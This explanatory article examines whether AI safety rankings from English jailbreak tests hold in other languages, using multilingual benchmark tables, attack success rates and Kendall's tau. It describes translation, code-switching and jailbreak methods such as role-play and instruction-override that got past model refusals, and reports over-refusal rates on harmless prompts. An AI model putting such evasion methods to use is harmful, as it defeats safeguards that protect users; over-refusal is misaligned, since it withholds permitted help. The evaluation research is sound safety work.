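# How the language of testing changes safety rankings of AI models

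## How models are ranked for safety and when a language change reverses the order

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. The companies that release them also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm. To measure how reliably a model refuses, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful prompts and count how often it helps anyway. By sending the same prompts to several models, they can rank the models from safest to least safe.

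Most of this testing takes place in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. English-only safety papers outnumbered those that covered other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and half of the English-only papers did not state which language they had studied. It is therefore usually unknown whether an English ranking would hold in Hindi or Swahili. There is plenty of evidence that models can behave less safely outside English, but the ranking would stay the same if every model got worse by the same amount.

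### How a ranking comes about

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026), a recent benchmark (a standard test that many models take), shows how a safety ranking is made. It started from 335 categories of risk based on laws and company policies, and used language models to write attack prompts for each category. It then sent 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese to 14 models. The grader, a language model called GPT-5.4-mini, gave each answer 1 point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive reply and nothing for full compliance. Each model's score is its average, and sorting the scores gives the ranking, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.89, Grok 4.3 at 0.72 and so on down to Mistral Large at 0.17. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked highest with a perfect 1.00, but only because a filter blocked every prompt before the model could process it.

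Most studies of language and safety count failures instead, so a lower number is better. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer; some papers call it the jailbreak success rate or the unsafe rate. A model could reach 0% by refusing everything, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, or how often a model refuses harmless requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated prompts in one of their test sets and refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The refusal figure may be too high, because human raters agreed with the "harmless" label for only 65% of such prompts.

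A model's safety ranking can also depend on the type of harmful prompt, even within one language. A jailbreak surrounds a direct harmful request with text meant to get past the model's refusal. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play, faked conversations and orders to ignore earlier instructions among the common types. Across the systems in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the baseline prompts to 18.65% under jailbreaks, but three systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreaks. Comparisons between languages therefore have to use the same type of prompt in each.

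### Ways of changing a prompt's language

A low-resource language, such as Swahili or Javanese, has little text available for training models, but researchers don't agree on how little. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of CommonCrawl, a huge public collection of web pages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses an older classification that also considers how much labelled data a language has. Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, is low-resource under the first definition and mid-resource under the second. Averages over "low-resource languages" from different papers may therefore cover different sets of languages.

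Researchers usually translate a test to use it in another language. A translated prompt keeps the original scenario, names and places, so a Korean translation of an American prompt is still about America. A localized prompt also replaces the institutions, places or events with ones from the target culture. To separate the effects of language and setting, Lee and colleagues prepared 670 prompts in four versions each: English with an American setting, English with a Korean setting, Korean with an American setting, and Korean with a Korean setting. Comparing a model's scores on the two versions with an American setting shows the effect of language, and comparing its scores on the two English versions shows the effect of setting.

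People who speak several languages often mix them within one message, which linguists call code-switching, or write a language in another script, such as Hindi in Latin letters, which is called transliteration. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) points out that code-switching is an everyday habit in much of Africa, although the safety literature mostly treats it as an attack. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text.

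### Two findings from 2023

The first two papers on this subject appeared in October 2023. In one, Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an existing English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to OpenAI's GPT-4 as direct requests, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 0.96% of the prompts in English, 53.08% in Zulu, 43.08% in Scots Gaelic, 28.85% in Hmong and 15.96% in Guarani.

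The widely cited 79% is the share of prompts for which the attack worked in at least one of these four languages, as if an attacker had tried them all. The matching figure for four high-resource languages was 10.96%. Later accounts tend to blur the difference between combined and single-language rates. Lemofouet and colleagues, for instance, compare the combined 79% with the rates for single high-resource languages, each below 15%. The rise in Zulu alone is still very large. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the answers were neither harmful nor refusals. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the prompt, which is harmless but isn't evidence of caution.

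Deng and colleagues built a test set called MultiJail from 315 English prompts. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 300 came from a collection in which people working with the AI company Anthropic had tried to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium-resource), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low-resource). The team gave all 3,150 prompts to ChatGPT and GPT-4, machine-translated the answers into English, and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid. They had first checked on a smaller set that GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of human graders.

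For direct requests, ChatGPT's average attack success rate was 4.34% in high-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's was 3.60% and 10.16%. These figures are the basis for the summary that requests in low-resource languages are about three times as likely to draw harmful answers. Lee and colleagues found that this gap had largely closed when they repeated the test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The high-resource averages exclude English, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 both stayed below 1%. Their low-resource rates were more than ten times their English rates.

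### The condition for a reversal

Neither headline says anything about rankings. Yong, Menghini and Bach tested a single model, and a threefold increase that struck ChatGPT and GPT-4 alike would leave the better one ahead. To see what does change an order, it helps to split each score into parts:

ASR of model *m* in language *L* = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*L*) + *g*(*m*, *L*)

English is the baseline, so *b* and *g* are zero there and the model effect *a*(*m*) is the model's English ASR. The language effect *b*(*L*) is the average change, across all the models compared, when the prompts move from English to *L*. The remainder is the model-by-language interaction *g*(*m*, *L*), which is how much more or less this model changed than the average. The language effect can be negative. Lee and colleagues measured harm scores about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, averaged over 14 models.

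Now take two models, A and B, and let A be the safer one in English. Subtracting A's score from B's gives the gap between them in language *L*:

gap in *L* = [*a*(B) − *a*(A)] + [*g*(B, *L*) − *g*(A, *L*)]

The language effect is the same for both models and drops out. However large it is, it cannot change who is ahead. The first bracket is the English gap, which is positive because A is safer. For the order to flip, the second bracket has to be negative and larger in size than the first, which means:

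*g*(A, *L*) − *g*(B, *L*) > *a*(B) − *a*(A)

The ranking reverses if the change of language reduces A's safety more than B's, by a margin larger than A's lead in English. If that margin equals A's lead, the models tie, and if the change reduces B's safety more, A's lead grows.

In a hypothetical example, model A has an ASR of 4% in English and model B has 8%. The table gives two possible results for Swahili.

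| | ASR of A | ASR of B | Language effect | Interaction of A | Interaction of B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Swahili, order kept | 14 | 18 | +10 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Swahili, order reversed | 20 | 11 | +9.5 | +6.5 | −6.5 | −9 |

In the first case, both models get worse by 10 points. In the second, A gets worse by 16 points and B by only 3. That 13-point difference is larger than A's 4-point lead in English, so B is safer by 9 points in Swahili. The average rise is almost the same in the two cases (10 points and 9.5), so a report that models are "about ten points less safe in Swahili" would fit either case. If the Swahili rates were instead 17% for A and 19% for B, A would have worsened by 2 points more than B, and its lead would shrink from 4 points to 2.

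The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In the first Swahili case, both models' rates rise by the same number of points, but A's rate becomes 3.5 times as high as before and B's only 2.25 times. There is therefore an interaction when the change is measured as a ratio, but none when it is measured in points. The reversal does not depend on this choice, because the lower of two rates stays lower on any scale that preserves their order.

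### The condition applied to real scores

The MultiJail results contain reversals of this kind, though Deng and colleagues did not present them as such. Besides ChatGPT and GPT-4, they tested three open models on the direct requests: Meta's Llama2-chat; Vicuna, which had no specific safety training; and SeaLLM-v2, which was made for Southeast Asian languages. The attack success rates against the models, in percent, include the following.

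| Model | English | Swahili | Bengali | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | 0.63 | 2.86 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 7.94 | 28.25 | 8.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 6.35 | 12.70 | 11.43 |
| SeaLLM-v2 | 1.27 | 30.48 | 26.03 | 6.03 |
| Vicuna | 57.14 | 40.95 | 23.49 | 21.90 |

ChatGPT gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4 in English and Javanese but more in Swahili and Bengali, so their order reverses in two of the three low-resource languages. Only the Bengali gap, 89 harmful answers against 40, is too wide to put down to chance. The Swahili gap is small (25 against 20), and English hardly separates the two models, with 2 harmful answers from ChatGPT and 3 from GPT-4 out of 315. When the team reran ChatGPT with some randomness in its answers, its English rate averaged 0.42% over three runs, a shift two thirds the size of its lead over GPT-4.

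The ranking is much firmer when a jailbreak is added to the same prompts. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 72.06% of the English prompts and GPT-4 to 28.25%, a gap of almost 44 points, and GPT-4 was also safer in all nine other languages. Javanese came closest to reversing the ranking. GPT-4's rate was 24 points higher in Javanese than in English, while ChatGPT's barely changed. The switch to Javanese therefore affected the two models very differently, but the difference was still much smaller than the English gap.

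However, a model with a wide lead in English can still rank lower in another language. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores, where higher is safer, from an earlier test in ten languages. ChatGPT led Google's PaLM-2 by 9.3 points in English (99.0 to 89.7) but trailed it in Bengali (62.6 to 78.1), because ChatGPT's score fell by 36.4 points and PaLM-2's by only 11.6. Which model is safer overall depends on how the scores are summarized. ChatGPT has the higher average across the ten languages, but PaLM-2 scores higher when each model is judged by its worst language (70.1 to 62.6).

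### Kendall's tau

With more than two models, some pairs may change places while others hold, and researchers need a single number for how far two rankings agree. The common choice is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of models. A pair is concordant if the same model is safer in both languages, and discordant if the two models have changed places. When there are no ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

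Tau is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated. Without Llama2-chat, the MultiJail table has four models, which make six pairs. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 change places between English and Swahili, so five pairs keep their order and one reverses, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Adding Llama2-chat, which ties with ChatGPT in English, brings the number of pairs to ten. Eight are concordant, one is discordant and one is neither. Dividing the difference between concordant and discordant pairs by ten gives 0.70, but by that formula even the English ranking compared with itself would reach only 0.90. A version called tau-b corrects for this by dividing by the square root of the number of pairs not tied in the first ranking times the number not tied in the second. The result is 7/√(9 × 10), or 0.74. For English and Bengali, five pairs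 are concordant and four are discordant, and tau-b drops to 0.11.

Much of the English order that Bengali appears to overturn was weak, because four of the five models gave between 2 and 4 harmful answers in English. Vicuna's apparent improvement, from 57.14% in English to 23.49% in Bengali, is unreliable because three quarters of its Bengali answers were invalid. Tau doesn't account for invalid answers or the size of the gaps between scores, so a swap between two nearly equal models lowers it exactly as much as a swap between the best and the worst.

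The same difficulty arises outside safety. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the political leanings of five models in English, French and Spanish, and finds that four or five of the ten pairs switch order when the language changes. With no ties, tau is between 0 and 0.2. It adds that models with very similar scores may switch order between runs in the same language. A low tau is therefore much stronger evidence that language affects the ranking when it comes from pairs like ChatGPT and PaLM-2, which were more than nine points apart in English, than from models so close that two or three answers could change their order.

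## The view that English rankings fail in other languages

Some researchers think English safety scores are a poor guide for choosing a model for people who write in Bengali or Turkish, because the model that looks safest in English may be among the least safe in those languages. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that English results do not predict a model's safety in other languages. Testing that claim requires giving several models the same prompts in several languages.

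### Eight open models before and after translation

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the widest comparison of this kind. They tested eight open models, which anyone can download and run, on two sets of English prompts. The first set is 200 direct requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety test, and the second is 500 prompts from the WildGuardMix collection, nearly all of them jailbreaks.

Safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the team first had a language model replace the words that made each prompt harmful with labelled blanks. The model then translated the rest and filled the blanks with harmful terms in the target language. This produced up to 15 variants of each request per language, in 59 languages besides English for HarmBench and 43 for WildGuardMix. The team also put the HarmBench requests through the same steps without translating them, which gives the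 "reworded English" column below. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | HarmBench, original English | HarmBench, reworded English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, original English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
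| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

When the HarmBench prompts are translated, Olmo falls from a three-way tie for first to last, while Llama rises from last to fifth. A developer who relied on the original English scores would have preferred Olmo to Gemma, but Olmo gave harmful answers to the translated prompts more than three times as often as Gemma did.

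Kendall's tau, calculated from the table, measures how closely the English and translated rankings agree. Eight models make 28 pairs. On HarmBench, 15 pairs keep their order after translation and 8 reverse. Four pairs tie in English and one ties in translation, so tau-b is (15 − 8)/√(24 × 27), or 0.27. On WildGuardMix, which has no ties, 23 pairs keep their order and 5 reverse, so tau is (23 − 5)/28, or 0.64. The four safest models there (Qwen, GPT-OSS, Apertus-v1.5 and Gemma) keep their order, and these five reversals all occur among the other four.

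Olmo accounts for much of the low HarmBench figure. It is involved in five of the eight reversals, and removing it raises tau-b from 0.27 to 0.62, close to the WildGuardMix value. So the English ranking misplaces one model badly and a few others moderately, which is a narrower failure than one would expect from 0.27.

### Reversals too large to be chance

Each original English score on HarmBench is based on 200 answers, so 0.0% and 0.5% differ by one answer. The reversal between Apertus-v1.5 and Qwen depends on that answer, and so does Olmo's English lead over Qwen.

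The wider gaps are less likely to be due to chance. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the result well) runs from 0 to about 1.9%. For Llama's 26 harmful answers, it runs from about 9% to 18%. Olmo's English lead over Llama was therefore not due to chance, and neither were its leads over Gemma, which gave 13 harmful answers, and the two older Apertus models, which gave 17 each. The gap between Llama and those two Apertus models is small enough to be due to chance.

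The translated rates are based on far more prompts, but these all come from the same 200 requests, so the rates are less precise than the number of prompts suggests. Agreement across languages is better evidence. Olmo's rate is higher than Llama's in at least 55 of the 59 translated languages, often by a wide margin (21.9% against 1.2% in Hungarian). However, Olmo's average rate is only 0.7 points above Apertus-70B's, so Olmo lost a large lead over that model without clearly falling behind it. The best-supported reversals on HarmBench are between Olmo and Llama and between Olmo and Gemma.

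In two of the five reversals on WildGuardMix, the English gap between the models was larger than chance would usually produce. Llama was less safe in English, at 6.7% compared with 2.8% for Olmo and 3.2% for Apertus-70B, but it was the safest of the three after translation. In the other three reversals, the English gap was 2.4 points or less.

Besides chance, differences in wording could also explain the disagreement, because the translated prompts are not worded the same as the originals. About 2,900 reworded English prompts help separate the effect of wording from that of language. Tau-b between the original and reworded English scores is 0.84, so rewording alone barely changes the ranking. Tau-b between the reworded English and translated scores is only 0.19, so the disagreement with other languages remains at least as large even with a much larger English sample. The test does not fully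 separate the two effects, since the team filled the blanks afresh in each language.

Llama's rate fell from 13.0% to 8.0% when the prompts were reworded in English, then to 5.3% when they were translated. Most of its apparent improvement outside English therefore came from the rewording rather than the change of language. Olmo's rate hardly changed with rewording (0.0% to 0.2%) but rose to 13.7% with translation.

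A second team, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), found clear ranking reversals with different models in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They gave six models 200 direct requests from HarmBench and the 520 from AdvBench in ten languages. GPT-4o graded the answers, and native speakers checked samples of its labels in every language except Swahili.

Their clearest case on direct requests involves two sizes of Llama-3.1. In English, the smaller 8B version looks safer. It gave 21 harmful answers out of 720 across the two prompt sets, against 46 from the larger 70B version. In Turkish, the 8B version gave 238 harmful answers and the 70B version gave 122. A Turkish company relying on the English scores would have chosen the version that was about twice as likely to help with a harmful request.

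Qwen2.5-14B changed rank the most. It had the lowest English rate of the six models on both prompt sets (2.0% on HarmBench and 0% on AdvBench). In Swahili it ranked fifth on HarmBench, at 39.5%, and last on AdvBench, at 44.8%. Tau between the English and Swahili rankings is 0.14 on HarmBench (corrected for ties) and −0.07 on AdvBench, so the English ranking gives almost no information about the Swahili one.

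Those two tau values need the same caution as before, because four of the six models gave between 0 and 3 harmful answers to the English AdvBench prompts. But one AdvBench reversal is far larger than chance would explain. Llama-3.1-70B gave 19 harmful answers in English and 113 in Swahili, while Qwen-14B gave none in English and 233 in Swahili. The main doubt about this result is the grading, which no Swahili speaker had checked.

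Atil and colleagues also describe English as the safest language for the open models and one of the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. If so, testing only in English would make the open models look too safe and Sonnet not safe enough. Their HarmBench figures support the claim about open models for three of the four. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, which gave harmful answers to 13.5% of prompts in English and 4.0% in Spanish. The evidence for the claim about Sonnet is much weaker. On HarmBench, Sonnet gave 12 harmful answers out of 200 in English, the same as in Swahili, and 3 in Bengali, its safest language. On AdvBench, it gave 2 out of 520 in English, which ranks in the middle of the ten languages.

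The two teams' results for Llama are also hard to reconcile, although both agree that language can reorder models. Neuwinger and colleagues measured 13.0% for Llama-3.3-70B on the original HarmBench requests, and Atil and colleagues measured 13.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. In German, however, Neuwinger's team measured 1.3% and Atil's measured 14.0%. In Turkish, the figures were 11.5% and 28.0%. The teams used different model versions, translations and graders, any of which could explain the discrepancies.

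### No single order outside English

A multilingual average can mislead buyers in the same way as English results. Olmo's average of 13.7% includes 2.4% in French and 3.9% in German, but 25.1% in Bengali and 25.8% in Albanian. It is the fifth safest of the eight models in French, ahead of Gemma, and the least safe in Albanian. In Japanese, Llama is the least safe, as it was in English, although its 14.5% is almost level with Apertus-70B's 14.3%.

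The average hides some reversals. Apertus-v1.5 is safer than Gemma in English and also on the average of the translated prompts (1.9% against 4.2%), so the pair counts as having kept its order. But Apertus-v1.5 was less safe in three African languages, giving harmful answers to 15.5% of the prompts in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa and 9.0% in Zulu, compared with 4.1%, 5.8% and 5.9% for Gemma. European languages make up more than half of the 59 languages, and Apertus-v1.5 does well in most of them. An average that gave more weight to African languages would rank the two models differently.

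Even languages spoken in the same country can produce different orders. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, tested five open models in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi. They took 300 harmful questions, had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one with six styles of persuasion (an appeal to authority, for example), and translated the results with Google Translate. This gave 1,800 jailbreak prompts per language. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each answer from 1 to 5, and ratings of 4 and 5 counted as successful attacks. The rates, in percent, were:

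| Model | Bengali | Hindi | Marathi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B | 26.1 | 68.3 | 37.7 | 23.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 74.7 | 68.7 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 81.7 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 73.5 |

The models rank in the same order in Hindi and Marathi, so tau between those languages is 1. Between Bengali and Punjabi it falls to 0.4, because Gemma moves from least safe in Bengali to second safest in Punjabi, passing three other models. Two of those three swaps depend on gaps of less than 2 points in one of the languages. The swap with Sarvam-M is better supported, since Gemma's rate was 7 points higher than Sarvam-M's in Bengali and 3 points lower in Punjabi.

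Nanda, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, is the safest in all four languages, but it leads Sarvam-M by only 0.4 points in Hindi and the next model by more than 42 points in Bengali. Its rank alone doesn't show how differently the change of language affected it and the other models. Mondal and colleagues warn that low rates in some of these languages may partly reflect weak command of the language.

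A smaller test of two other models, limited to prompts about physical harm, showed a sharper reversal. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was safer than Llama-3.3-70B in Hindi (34.8% against 48.3%) but less safe in Punjabi (52.2% against 39.4%). Both gaps are around 13 points, although the prompts come from only about 30 distinct questions.

These results are weaker evidence about English itself, because the main comparison with English averages the five models together. Mondal and colleagues report averages of 66.2% in English, 72.3% in Hindi and 58.6% in Punjabi, which cannot show whether any two models changed places. The study does show that testing in one widely spoken Indian language instead of English would not establish how the models rank in the others.

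### Larger reversals under jailbreaks

Direct requests seldom succeed against the best-defended models, so these models all score near zero and small differences decide their order. Jailbreaks spread the scores out, which makes reversals easier to see. Atil and colleagues repeated their tests with two jailbreaks, one based on formal logic and the other on instructions that its developers had tuned against GPT-4o. The second produced the largest reversals in their data. The table shows its success rates in percent.

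| Language | GPT-4o, HarmBench | Sonnet 4, HarmBench | GPT-4o, AdvBench | Sonnet 4, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Spanish | 7.5 | 14.5 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 51.9 |
| Turkish | 5.0 | 44.0 | 2.9 | 50.6 |
| Swahili | 37.5 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 51.3 |
| Bengali | 82.0 | 13.0 | 92.5 | 12.3 |

In English, Sonnet 4 resisted this jailbreak almost perfectly and GPT-4o did not. In Turkish, the attack worked on Sonnet about half the time and on GPT-4o only rarely. On HarmBench, the attack's success rate from English to Turkish rose by 44 points for Sonnet and fell by 10 for GPT-4o. That 54-point difference is more than three times Sonnet's 15-point lead in English.

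GPT-4o was also the safer of the two models in Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, on both prompt sets. Spanish and Chinese are high-resource languages, so the problem isn't limited to low-resource ones. In Bengali, GPT-4o was the less safe model, as it was in English, but by a much larger margin because it gave harmful answers to most of the prompts.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the view. The gap between the models is wide in English, the reversals in several major languages are also wide, and they recur on a second set of prompts. But the evidence covers only one attack, and the English ranking held under the formal-logic jailbreak, where Sonnet was safer than GPT-4o in all ten languages on both prompt sets.

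Reversals also appear among the leading models of early 2026. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on jailbreaks written for ten countries, each in one of that country's main languages. Each country has 450 prompts, which native speakers helped select. Half of the topics are the same for every country, and half are local, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. Partial or indirect help counts as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for six of the countries.

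| Model | US | France | Germany | Japan | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 21.1 | 38.9 | 26.2 |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 29.1 | 40.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.1 | 42.7 | 52.0 | 62.4 | 74.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 30.4 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 61.8 | 78.4 |
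| GPT-5-mini | 37.3 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 52.9 | 36.2 | 58.0 | 45.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 94.0 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 97.8 |

Gemini-3-Flash is safer than GPT-5.4 by 11.3 points on the American prompts but less safe by 28.9 points on the Korean ones. Its rate rises by 45 points from the American set to the Korean set, while GPT-5.4's rises by only 5. Each model is the safer one in five of the ten countries, so the American result alone would not help a developer choose between them.

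The overall ranking is more stable than this pair. Tau between the American ranking and each of the other nine ranges from 0.64 for the UAE to 0.82 for France and Indonesia. Mistral-Large-3 is the least safe in every country, and one of the two Claude models is always the safest. Most changes in rank are in the middle of the table.

Choi and colleagues used prompts whose content differed across the ten languages, which limits what their comparison can show about language. The Korean prompts, for example, are also about Korea, so a higher attack success rate in Korean could come from the language or the local content. The choice of local topics seems to matter little. Averaged over the ten models, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time on local topics and 44.2% on shared topics, though the prompts on shared topics also mention local banks, apps and laws.

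The way the team collected the attacks may matter more. For every harmful question, an automated attacker rewrote the prompt until it worked on each of three "probe" models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash). All three are related to the models that change places in the rankings. A third of the Korean prompts are in the test because they had worked on a Gemini model in Korean. If Gemini models share particular weaknesses in Korean, the Korean set will contain more prompts that exploit those weaknesses, and Gemini-3-Flash will look worse there than it would on prompts chosen differently. The same process could make GPT-5.4 look worse wherever OpenAI's models share a weakness. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may affect the models unequally.

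Grok-4.20 and Qwen3.5-397B are less exposed to this objection because neither is related to any of the probes. Grok was safer on the American prompts, where 14 of 450 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 32 against Qwen. Qwen was safer in every other country except the UAE, by 23 percentage points in Germany and almost 29 in Spain. Grok's attack success rate was at least 21% in all nine countries outside the United States, so its 3.1% rate on the American prompts is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. It would take a four-version test like the one Lee and colleagues built for Korean to tell whether Grok is weaker in German or weaker on requests about Germany.

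## The view that the broad order of models holds across languages

Even in the test where Grok and Qwen change places, a Claude model is always safest and Mistral-Large-3 is always last. Choi and colleagues also averaged the ten models' attack success rates by language, and these averages range from 34.5% in English to 57.0% in Arabic. That 22.5-point difference is smaller than the gap between the safest and least safe models, which is 99 points on the American prompts and 89 points on the Emirati ones.

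This pattern is the basis of the opposite view. It holds that English scores can distinguish strong models from weak ones, though not close competitors, and that this broad order carries over to other languages. The view combines the claims that leading models are now nearly as safe in other languages as in English and that models differ from each other more than any one model differs between languages.

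The first claim alone isn't enough to determine whether rankings change with the language. Two models keep their order if the changes in their scores differ by less than the lead one had over the other.

### The repeat of MultiJail

The best evidence for the first claim comes from the Korea AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues reported giving 13 recent models the MultiJail prompts in the original ten languages and collecting 81,900 answers. The models answered unsafely 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones.

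That is a gap of 2.3 points. On direct requests in 2023, the gap was 10.6 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 for GPT-4. The 2023 figures leave out English, which the new high-resource average includes. Including it would have made the 2023 gaps wider.

Individual models vary widely around the average. The table gives each model's unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus its rate in high-resource ones, in percentage points.

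| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

The first three models account for the whole average gap. The other ten average −0.2 points, so the gap has closed for them. Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within 1 point. This is true of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro is at +2.8 in their own list.

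Their significance tests are harder to accept, and the sizes of the gaps are better evidence. They report p = 0.24 for the overall gap, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But the two groups of languages contain about 57,000 answers, and an ordinary chi-square test on that many would find a 2.3-point gap highly significant. A p-value of 0.24 would fit a sample of about 1,900. They also mark Qwen's 1.5-point gap as significant but not Llama 3.1-8B's 17.4-point gap.

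Judging by the gaps between high-resource and low-resource scores, the rankings are fairly stable across languages. Among the four OpenAI and Anthropic models, these gaps differ by about half a point at most, so any larger lead in the high-resource languages would remain in the low-resource ones. Among the last ten models in the table, any lead of more than 4.3 points would remain. But Llama 3.1-8B could lose a lead of almost 19 points over Qwen 3 or Kimi K2.

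*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a smaller joint study by government AI safety institutes, is consistent with this view. It tested two models in ten languages and let human annotators overrule the automatic grader. Safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) confirms that Llama 3.1-8B is an exception. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but it gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3% of 375) to the same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Only an automatic grader labelled those answers.

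### AIR-BENCH Live with English taken out

Checking the second claim, about the size of the differences between models, requires scores for each model. *AIR-BENCH Live*, from July 2026, compares its 14 models' scores on the 670 English prompts with their scores on the full set, which adds prompts in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. In the published figures, the top four and bottom three models keep their places. Gemini 2.5 Flash falls the furthest, from sixth to joint tenth.

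However, the four-language score includes the English prompts, so a quarter of it is the very result it is being compared with. All four languages have the same number of prompts, which makes it possible to recover the average for the other three:

score outside English = (4 × four-language score − English score) / 3

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gives (4 × 0.53 − 0.65)/3, or about 0.49. The table applies the formula to 12 of the models, leaving out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose perfect scores came from a filter. A higher score means a safer model. Because the published scores are rounded, the last column could be off by about 0.01.

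| Model | English | All four languages | Outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
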